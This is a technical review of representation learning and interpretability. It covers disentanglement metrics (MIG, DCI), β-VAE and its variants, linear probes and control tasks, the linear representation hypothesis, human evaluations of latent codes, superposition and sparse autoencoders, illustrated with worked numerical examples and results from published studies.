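*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). The gap for a factor is its mutual information with the most informative coordinate minus its mutual information with the second most informative, divided by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average gap over all factors. In the code (a, a + b), the first coordinate gives the full 1 bit about a. The second gives 0.5 bits, because a sum of 0 or 2 reveals a and a sum of 1 does not. The gap for a is therefore 0.5. For b, the coordinates give 0 and 0.5 bits, so the gap is also 0.5, and the MIG is 0.5.

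DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes training a probe to predict each factor from the code and recording how important each coordinate is for each prediction. For the code (a, a + b), a linear probe takes a directly from the first coordinate and computes b as the second minus the first. With all variables rescaled to variance 1, the first coordinate has an importance of 1 for a and 0.41 for b, or 71% and 29% of its total. The entropy of these shares is 0.87 bits, so the coordinate's disentanglement is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. The second coordinate matters only for b, so it scores 1. The average of the two scores, weighted by each coordinate's total importance, is 0.38. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the coordinates, and measures whether a single coordinate is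 enough to predict that factor.

| Code | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a + b) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1 |
| (a + b, a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Informativeness, which measures prediction accuracy, is perfect for all three. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all three DCI scores equal 1 with a linear probe, and the code has as many coordinates as there are factors, then the code consists of the factors themselves, possibly reordered or with their signs flipped.

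Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes DCI for giving a score of only 0.6 to a code in which each coordinate reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly.

### β-VAE and total correlation

The best-known method for learning disentangled codes without labels is the β-VAE. It is a variational autoencoder whose penalty on each input's Gaussian cloud has a weight β, usually above 1:

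reconstruction error + β × (divergence of the cloud from N(0, I))

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes β as restricting how much information the code can carry, which encourages independent coordinates but makes reconstructions worse.

The loss of information comes from the mutual information between input and code, which is part of the average penalty. The rest of the penalty, the divergence of the pooled codes from N(0, I), splits into the dependence between the coordinates and the mismatch between each coordinate's own distribution and N(0, 1). The β-VAE penalises all of these more heavily. FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), puts extra weight only on the dependence between the coordinates, which is called the total correlation:

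KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

Here q(z) is the pooled distribution of the codes. β-TCVAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, adds an equivalent penalty but estimates it differently.

The total correlation of two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). It is 0.22 for height and weight and 0 for size and build, so penalising total correlation favours the entangled code, size and build. For independent Gaussian factors with equal variance, the penalty is zero at every rotation, so it favours no particular axes.

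### Why the axes line up

The prior N(0, I) doesn't favour any axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the variational objective stays the same if the encoder rotates the code and the decoder rotates it back. Yet the coordinates of a trained β-VAE often match single factors, so changing one coordinate may turn a face from left to right and change little else.

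They argue that representations line up with the axes because the usual encoder can produce only some Gaussian clouds. Designers give it one noise variance per coordinate to keep the computation simple, so it can stretch a cloud along the coordinate axes but not at an angle to them. This restriction breaks the symmetry between rotations.

The running example with eigenvalues 4 and 1 shows how. Let the mean codes have variance 1 in every direction, so that the decoder's columns are 2u₁ and u₂. Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² then adds a reconstruction error of

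4σ₁² + σ₂²

When the clouds are small, the divergence penalty depends on the noise only through −½(ln σ₁² + ln σ₂²), so it is the same for any pair of variances with the same product. If this product is 0.0001, the error is smallest, at 0.04, when σ₁² = 0.005 and σ₂² = 0.02, so the coordinate that affects the output more gets less noise.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both decoder columns a squared length of 2.5, so the two coordinates matter equally and the encoder does best by giving each a variance of 0.01. The error rises to 0.05. An encoder that could tilt its clouds would keep the error at 0.04 for every rotation, so no rotation would be better than another.

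When the product of the noise variances is fixed, the smallest possible error grows with the product of the columns' lengths. In two dimensions, the columns span a parallelogram whose area stays the same when the code rotates. Among parallelograms with the same area, rectangles have the smallest product of side lengths, so the best rotation makes the columns orthogonal. Hadamard's inequality gives the same result in higher dimensions.

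With a nonlinear decoder, the columns are derivatives, each showing how the output changes when one coordinate of the current code changes slightly. The noise favours orthogonal derivatives around each input's code, so Rolínek and colleagues call the effect local orthogonality.

The proof holds the mean reconstructions fixed and considers only the error from the noise. It also assumes that every coordinate is either precise or unused. This was a good approximation in their experiments, where the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training. The result on its own is weaker than PCA, because orthogonal derivatives are not enough to determine the axes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) acknowledge this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* and supply a further proof for a simplified linear network. As with linear autoencoders,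 the scores must also be uncorrelated. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) similarly attributes the effect to the combination of independence, which comes from the prior, and local orthogonality, which comes from the clouds.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder's Gaussian distributions tilt relative to the latent axes. They used dSprites, a dataset of simple shape images, and a square of points that a random network had mapped nonlinearly into six dimensions. Their disentanglement score resembles the mutual information gap (MIG) but also works for continuous factors. They also measured the decoder's distance to orthogonality, which is zero when the decoder is perfectly aligned.

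| Network | dSprites: distance | dSprites: score | Bent square: distance | Bent square: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| β-VAE with tilted clouds | 1.73 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Allowing tilted clouds removed nearly all of the β-VAE's advantage, as the explanation predicts. Across repeated runs of the standard β-VAE on dSprites, networks whose derivatives were closer to orthogonal tended to score higher.

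Like PCA, the method fails when the factors have equal variance. On a flat square, a linear β-VAE aligned its axes arbitrarily and scored 0.51 on average. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. The two factors were independent in all three cases, so the axes became recoverable because of the difference in variance, not because of independence.

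### When the data stop cooperating

If a β-VAE follows local principal directions, it disentangles the factors only when the factors happen to lie along those directions. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by changing the images slightly without changing the factors. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the most and least disentangled. They trained another network to add a small pattern to each image that makes the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. The pattern depends only on the image's factors, so it adds no new source of variation.

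They then trained new networks on the altered images. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs on 3DShapes. The control is random noise of the same maximum size.

| Method | Original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All four variational methods got much worse, including SlowVAE, which is designed to use the way factors change over time and has a proof of identifiability. The altered images did not affect PCL, which also uses time but is not a variational autoencoder. The evidence is weaker on dSprites, because random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.14, while the designed pattern lowered it to 0.07.

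Penalising total correlation did not protect FactorVAE or β-TCVAE, so their success on the original images probably also depended on how those images vary. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data are structured so conveniently. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) also concludes from their work that the principal directions of the training data determine what a variational autoencoder disentangles.

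### Twelve thousand models

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had already questioned whether the methods were reliable. They proved that without assumptions about both the model and the data, an entangled code can always fit as well as a disentangled one. They then trained more than 12,000 networks, using six variational methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets.

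The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This matters because users cannot reliably tell which runs went well. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, and found no pattern clear enough for choosing a model. They also chose the method and strength on one dataset with labels and used them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance. When the measure of disentanglement also changed, the figure fell to 54.9%. When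 the dataset and measure stayed the same and only the seed changed, it was still only 80.7%.

The penalties mostly succeeded in decorrelating the noisy samples that the decoder receives during training. But users normally take the mean of each cloud as the code, and for most methods the total correlation of these means unexpectedly increased with the strength of the penalty.

One proposed way around the selection problem, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking, is to train with several seeds and prefer settings that give consistent codes. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses this approach but notes that there still appears to be no label-free way to tell good seeds from bad ones.

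### Correlated factors in practice

The datasets in these experiments contain every combination of factors equally often, unlike most real data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of body height and foot length. People can easily imagine a tall person with small feet, but a network trained on few such examples may encode height and foot length as a single "size". Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are correlated and the prior treats the coordinates as independent, a model can match the data's distribution only with an entangled code. A disentangled model would generate too many tall people with small feet.

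To see how much this matters, they trained 4,260 networks, most of them on versions of standard datasets in which two factors were correlated. On 3DShapes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. With the strongest correlation, the entanglement score for this pair was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. With the weakest correlation it was 0.13, and with none it was 0.08. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle increase together, and another followed the direction across it, much like size and build in the earlier example. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets. On dSprites, the strongest correlation gave a score of 0.17, against 0.13 for the other pairs.

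An overall score can hide this problem. The network with the highest DCI score among the 180 trained on the strongly linked 3DShapes images still mixed size and angle in two of its coordinates. But it could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were not in its training data, so it had learned the separate effects of the two factors without giving each its own axis.

A small amount of outside information greatly improved disentanglement. Fitting a linear correction to the two mixed coordinates with 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave a perfect DCI score, even though the training data did not identify which factor had changed.

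Łazęcka (2026) proves in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that, even with labels, forcing the coordinates to be independent makes them match the labels less well when the labelled variables are correlated. For example, height and weight are correlated, so a designer has to choose between a coordinate that represents weight and one that is independent of height.

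### Recent results without labels

Scores have improved since the 2019 study. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Its own method reaches a DCI score of 0.84 on 3DShapes, 0.46 on MPI3D (images of a robot arm) and 0.37 on Cars3D, compared with 0.61, 0.24 and 0.16 for FactorVAE. But a different metric can reverse the ranking. On Cars3D, FactorVAE scores 0.91 and the new method scores 0.88 on the metric introduced with FactorVAE.

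Random seeds still matter for some methods. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the β-VAE's DCI score on dSprites ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 across seeds, while the scores of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE varied little.

Some newer methods are based on explicit assumptions about the data. Cliff, from *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), looks for sudden jumps in the density of the codes and aligns them with the axes. It beats other methods on data built to have such jumps and is competitive on 3DShapes. Natural factors may or may not have these jumps, but one can check for them in a particular dataset.

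Most of this evidence still comes from artificial images. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) calls dSprites the most commonly used benchmark and warns that its independent factors and simple binary pixels lack the complexity of real images. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) aims to separate two broad aspects of paintings, style and content. It argues that one coordinate per factor is the wrong goal for paintings because style and content interact.

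*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, also allows a factor such as age or hair colour to occupy several coordinates instead of one. It automatically identifies which coordinates belong to each factor by training a classifier for that factor and checking which coordinates the classifier relies on. This method requires labels for every factor.

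## Readable by a linear probe and readable by a person

Researchers who call a code interpretable can mean any of four things. A property of the input may be linearly decodable, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates predicts it. The property may lie along a single coordinate, as in a disentangled code. A person may be able to say what that coordinate represents after looking at examples. Or a person may be able to use the coordinate to predict or change what the network does.

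None of these guarantees the next. In the code for size and build, a person's weight can be decoded perfectly as half the difference between the two coordinates, but neither coordinate is weight. The accuracies reported for LeJEPA and PolarReg measure only linear decodability.

### What a probe can absorb

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from a frozen network's activations. For a code z it computes wᵀz + b, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.

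Now replace the code with Az, where A is any invertible matrix. If the probe's weights become A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, times w), its output is

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = wᵀz

and every prediction stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the constant b lets the probe absorb a shift of the code as well.

With the two coins, a probe for a needs weights (1, 0) on the code (a, b) and weights (½, ½) on the code (a + b, a − b). It is always right in both cases, although the second code had a disentanglement score of 0. Without a penalty on the weights, neither aligning the axes with the factors nor scrambling them changes the best accuracy a probe can reach. High probe accuracy is therefore no evidence that a person could read the axes. The same is true of probes with hidden layers, because their first layer can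 undo A.

A ridge penalty, which adds c‖w‖² to the probe's loss, reduces the set of linear maps A of the code that the probe can compensate for. To make the same predictions after A is applied, the probe needs weights A⁻ᵀw, which are as long as w for every w only if A is a rotation or a reflection. As in Balestriero and LeCun's argument for isotropic codes, the penalty shrinks weights most in the directions where the code varies least. With c = 0.05, the probe underestimates the weight for a fair coin a by 17% if the encoder outputs a, and by 95% if it outputs a/10. Rotating the code still does not affect the probe's predictions, although in a whitened code readable axes differ from unreadable ones only by a rotation.

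Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values favours aligned axes. A 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Their squares still add up to 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41.

The form of the penalty matters most when labels are scarce. If there are fewer labelled examples than coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) left two subject areas out of a study of scientific abstracts because each had fewer than 4,000 samples, while some of the models had more than 4,000 coordinates.

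When labels are few, aligned axes can help if the probe is chosen by searching single coordinates. Suppose a code has 1,000 independent yes-or-no coordinates, one of which is the property. With 20 labels, the chance that any of the other 999 matches them all is about 0.1%, so the search almost always finds the right one. An ordinary linear probe can combine all the coordinates, and infinitely many combinations would fit the same 20 labels. The diamond sensors showed a milder version of this effect, with ODIN's advantage in predicting temperature disappearing once the linear model could use every coordinate.

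### Probes that memorise

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

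| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Weight decay and fewer training sentences could also make such probes more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize them, did not consistently make them more selective.

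Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to recover there.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method. Its probe reached 74.48% on the control task of random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. But if the activations identify the word, they contain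 much of what the control task requires.

The right control depends on what a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To account for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC, the probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one, is higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

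Control tasks do not make a linear probe sensitive to the choice of axes. Applying an invertible linear map to the representation does not change an unpenalised probe's accuracy on the real task or the control task, so the difference between the two accuracies also stays the same.

### Reading a property and changing it

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the common objection that a successful probe proves that information is linearly available, but not that the model uses that direction. Researchers usually respond by intervening on the activations to see whether the output changes, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. Saglam and colleagues compared activations for the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step, and found that a linear classifier could tell the two sets apart. When they added the difference between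 the two sets' average activations to the models' activations, the models reliably produced step-by-step answers without the instruction.

The direction a probe uses to read a property is generally not the direction that changes it. In the earlier example, one cause acts along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the measurements raises the first cause by 1. A probe that reads the first cause has to cancel the second, so its weights are (1, −0.75), which point 37 degrees away from (1, 0). Adding these weights to the measurements raises the first cause by 1.56 and also lowers the second by 0.94.

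If the second cause acted along (0.995, 0.1), almost parallel to the first, the probe's weights would be (1, −9.95), about 84 degrees from the first cause's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a probe's weights can be nearly orthogonal to the direction of its cause, and that the two must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1. Yao and colleagues give a more basic reason to distinguish them. When the code z changes to Az, a displacement v becomes Av while a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw, so whether the two match depends on the choice of coordinates.

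Interventions can mislead too. Suppose coordinate p tracks a property but has no effect on the output, while q affects the output but stays constant on real inputs. An experimenter takes the activation for one input and replaces only its component along the diagonal between p and q with the component from another input. If the two inputs differ by 1 in p, the replacement moves p and q by ½ each, and the change in q alters the output. The network then appears to use the property along the diagonal, although it does not do so on real inputs.

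In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that methods that search for such subspaces can create illusions of this kind. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

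### Directions, and the angles between them

The success of probes and steering led to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because a result for one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models.

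Whether a property is linear also depends on how researchers define it. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as the current player's and the opponent's, the probes reached 99%.

The hypothesis provides no way to measure the angle between two directions. A language model's final layer gives token y a probability proportional to

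exp(λᵀγ_y)

where λ is the final activation and γ_y is the token's output vector. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, multiplying every γ_y by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The angles do change, so two directions can be orthogonal in one description of a model and at 50 degrees in another that behaves identically. PCA inherits the problem, since ranking directions by variance requires a way to compare lengths in different directions.

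Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language. In a form given by *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), their causal inner product amounts to whitening the output vectors and then measuring angles as usual:

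⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Park and colleagues prove that this choice links the direction that measures a concept to the direction that changes it, and they report supporting experiments with LLaMA-2.

In the example with two causes, orthogonality in the whitened space does not single out the right axes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v is zero for the causes' directions, as one would hope for independent causes, even though these directions are not perpendicular in the ordinary sense. But it is also zero for the two principal components, which mix the causes.

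Critics also doubt the empirical evidence. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so we would expect near-orthogonality by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found by Park and colleagues appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the directions favoured by the causal inner product help transfer concepts between languages, and found no measurable improvement across 17 models and four language pairs.

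### Why linear structure appears at all

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces linear structure to training on next-word prediction, combined with the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. Lee and colleagues caution that this theory, like Park and colleagues' theory, covers only the last layer.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that because parts of a transformer pass information on through linear maps, whatever those maps read must be linearly available. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs, the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the network still arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. A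 linear output layer therefore seems to force a linearly readable structure that training only sometimes produces without it.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain probes in terms of roles and fillers. They propose that a sentence's representation is a sum of terms that each bind a word (the filler) to its role, such as "chef" to the object, and that a probe for the object undoes that binding. Probes they built directly from a fitted model of this structure worked about as well as trained probes.

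None of these explanations implies that individual coordinates are readable. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make the gap explicit. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that the text almost determines the concepts behind it, they prove that a model's final activation is approximately

A·(log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text) + b

The concepts enter the activations linearly, but the matrix A mixes them. A probe trained with labels can learn to pick out one concept, but an analyst without labels has to undo the mixture, and many different solutions reproduce the same activations.

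### Tests with people

Testing whether people understand a code requires human participants. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a slider for each code coordinate, a decoded image that changed as they moved the sliders, and a target image to match. The researchers expected people who understood the sliders to reach the target more often and more efficiently. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

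In one experiment, 15 online workers per dataset tried three codes with five coordinates each. The datasets were dSprites and Sinelines, which contains curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. One of the codes, "true factors", used the variables that had generated the data.

| Dataset | Code | Disentanglement (DCI) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
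| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, people did better with more disentangled codes, which is some of the best evidence that axis alignment helps a human reader. But they still failed a quarter of the shape puzzles even when every slider controlled exactly one factor. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the choice of axes, because the autoencoder's code differs from the true factors by more than a rotation. It did not include a code with PCA's ordering or orthogonality.

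The digits have no known factors. People solved 38% of the digit puzzles with an ordinary autoencoder, 40% with a variational one and 62% with a β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels and had a separate control for the digit. Ross and colleagues excluded participants who solved no digit puzzles, which probably inflates the scores for the hardest codes.

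Ten students also thought aloud and tried to label the sliders for the digits. They gave similar names to the digit control in the code trained with digit labels ("number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit"). Their names for one slider of the unsupervised β-TCVAE differed ("thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0"), and few could label any slider of the ordinary autoencoder. Participants who did not understand the sliders sometimes solved the puzzle anyway, by moving one slider at a time while watching the match score.

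More coordinates made even the best code harder to follow. Students rated their understanding of it at 3.6 out of 5 when it had five coordinates, and a separate group rated theirs at 2.4 when it had ten. Ross and colleagues suspect that people cannot understand a code with 100 coordinates unless only a few matter at a time.

In a second task, participants saw rows of images in which one coordinate varied, similar to the evidence in most papers on disentanglement, then judged whether that coordinate was low, medium or high in a new image. This task did not reliably separate good codes from bad ones. In a version that grouped example images by the coordinate's value, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder on Sinelines and 65% with the true factors. The autoencoder's examples looked so alike within each group that matching a new image to its group was easy, while a wave looks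 almost the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase. Participants in the think-aloud sessions said they matched pictures without working out what the coordinate meant.

### Top examples and automated scores

Large models have too many coordinates for slider tests, so researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how this can fail for BERT, a language model released in 2018. The sentences that most activate a neuron in one dataset may share an obvious theme, but that theme may not hold in other datasets. The same happens with weighted sums of neurons. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. It recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

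A coordinate that mixes two causes, with value s₁ + s₂, is enough to produce this effect. In a collection where s₂ hardly varies, the top examples all have a high s₁, so a reader names the coordinate after the first cause. The same coordinate seems to represent the second cause to a reader whose collection hardly varies in s₁, and both readers describe their own examples correctly.

An automated interpretability score replaces the human reader with a language model. The model receives passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, such as by correlation or the share of passages classified correctly. Unlike a linear probe's accuracy, this score depends on the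 choice of axes, because rotating them changes which passages activate each coordinate.

The choice of test passages can inflate a description's accuracy. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages. The ten with the strongest activations are all about bees, and the other 90 are about unrelated subjects. If the active half of the test comes from the top ten, the description "bees" can classify every passage correctly. If it comes from all 100, the description fits only a tenth of the active passages, and its accuracy falls to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

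A description can also be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to bees, which appear in 0.1% of passages, but its description is "animals", which appear in 2%. On a test with equal numbers of active passages and random inactive ones, the description classifies about 99% of the passages correctly, because few random passages mention animals. But only one in 20 passages about animals activates the feature. If the inactive test passages were all about other animals, the accuracy would be 50%.

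## Sparse and orthogonal directions in language models

A code with d perpendicular axes can hold at most d features. Suppose that nonzero vectors v₁, v₂, … are all perpendicular to one another and that a weighted sum of them is zero. The inner product of that sum with vⱼ is vⱼ's weight times the squared length of vⱼ, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and d dimensions cannot contain more than d linearly independent vectors.

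Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions per layer, but the text it models mentions far more than 2,304 people, places and ideas. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra features along directions that are not orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on artificial features. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, and the number stored grew as the features became rarer.

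### Three features in a plane

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, and the activation x is the sum of the active vectors. Each feature then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the covariance matrix of x is

S = 0.09·(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ) = 0.135·I

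The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axis. Varimax cannot recover the features either, because it returns two axes and there are three features.

Sparse coding looks instead for a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can represent each input using only a few of them. About 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so they lie along f₁, f₂ or f₃. If the dictionary consists of those three vectors, each of these inputs can be written with a single coefficient of 1. If we turn the dictionary by 30 degrees, each of them lies between two dictionary vectors and requires two coefficients, which add up to 1.73. By the triangle inequality, non-negative coefficients on unit vectors must add up to at least 1 to produce a vector of length 1, and they add up to exactly 1 only if the dictionary contains that vector. Minimising the sum of the coefficients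 therefore finds all three features.

This arrangement causes errors when features are active together. A simple way to read the features is to take the inner product of x with each direction and replace negative results with zero. For x = f₁, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which gives the correct result, (1, 0, 0). But if f₁ and f₂ are both active, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), half of what it should be. This kind of error affects only 2.7% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, more than one would be active on half of all inputs, and storing fewer features would work better.

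The triangle is a tight frame, a set of vectors f whose outer products ffᵀ sum to a multiple of the identity matrix. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features in these toy models separate into subspaces and form a tight frame within each, if the model uses all its capacity. If the features in a subspace are equally active and independent, PCA can find the subspace but not the features inside it.

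Nobody knows how far these shapes carry over to real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* also found pentagons and tetrahedra, but suggests that they were partly peculiar to its setup. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a different training objective gives different arrangements, and correlated features can form clusters or cycles.

### The sparse autoencoder

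A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary from a model's activations. In the basic form described by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, it computes

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the code's absolute values. The columns of W_D, which form the dictionary, have length 1, because otherwise the network could halve the penalty by halving z and doubling the columns. The code has many more coordinates than the input, often 32 times as many. Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder this wide could copy its input, because it has no bottleneck.

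The penalty also shrinks the code. If x = f₁ and λ = 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is smallest at z = 0.9, so the SAE understates the feature by 10%. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest coordinates and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch rather than to each input, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

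A PCA code with 64 components uses the same 64 directions for every input, while an SAE with 64 active units can use a different 64 for each input, drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands.

### Components, neurons and clusters

In 2023, researchers compared several sets of directions in a layer with 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M, a small research model. They scored each direction's interpretability automatically, as the correlation between its real activations and those a language model predicted from a description. Sparse coding scored higher than PCA, ICA, random directions and the neurons themselves. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no more interpretable than the neurons. *The Assistant Axis* found the same pattern, with a clear meaning for the first component and vaguer meanings for later ones.

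The advantage of sparse coding depended on how the researchers scored the descriptions. In another part of the model, its average score was no higher than that of individual coordinates. But when the researchers scored strongly activating passages and random passages separately, sparse coding scored higher on both. A description could get a higher combined score by distinguishing the two kinds of passage, even if it could not predict which words in a passage would activate the feature.

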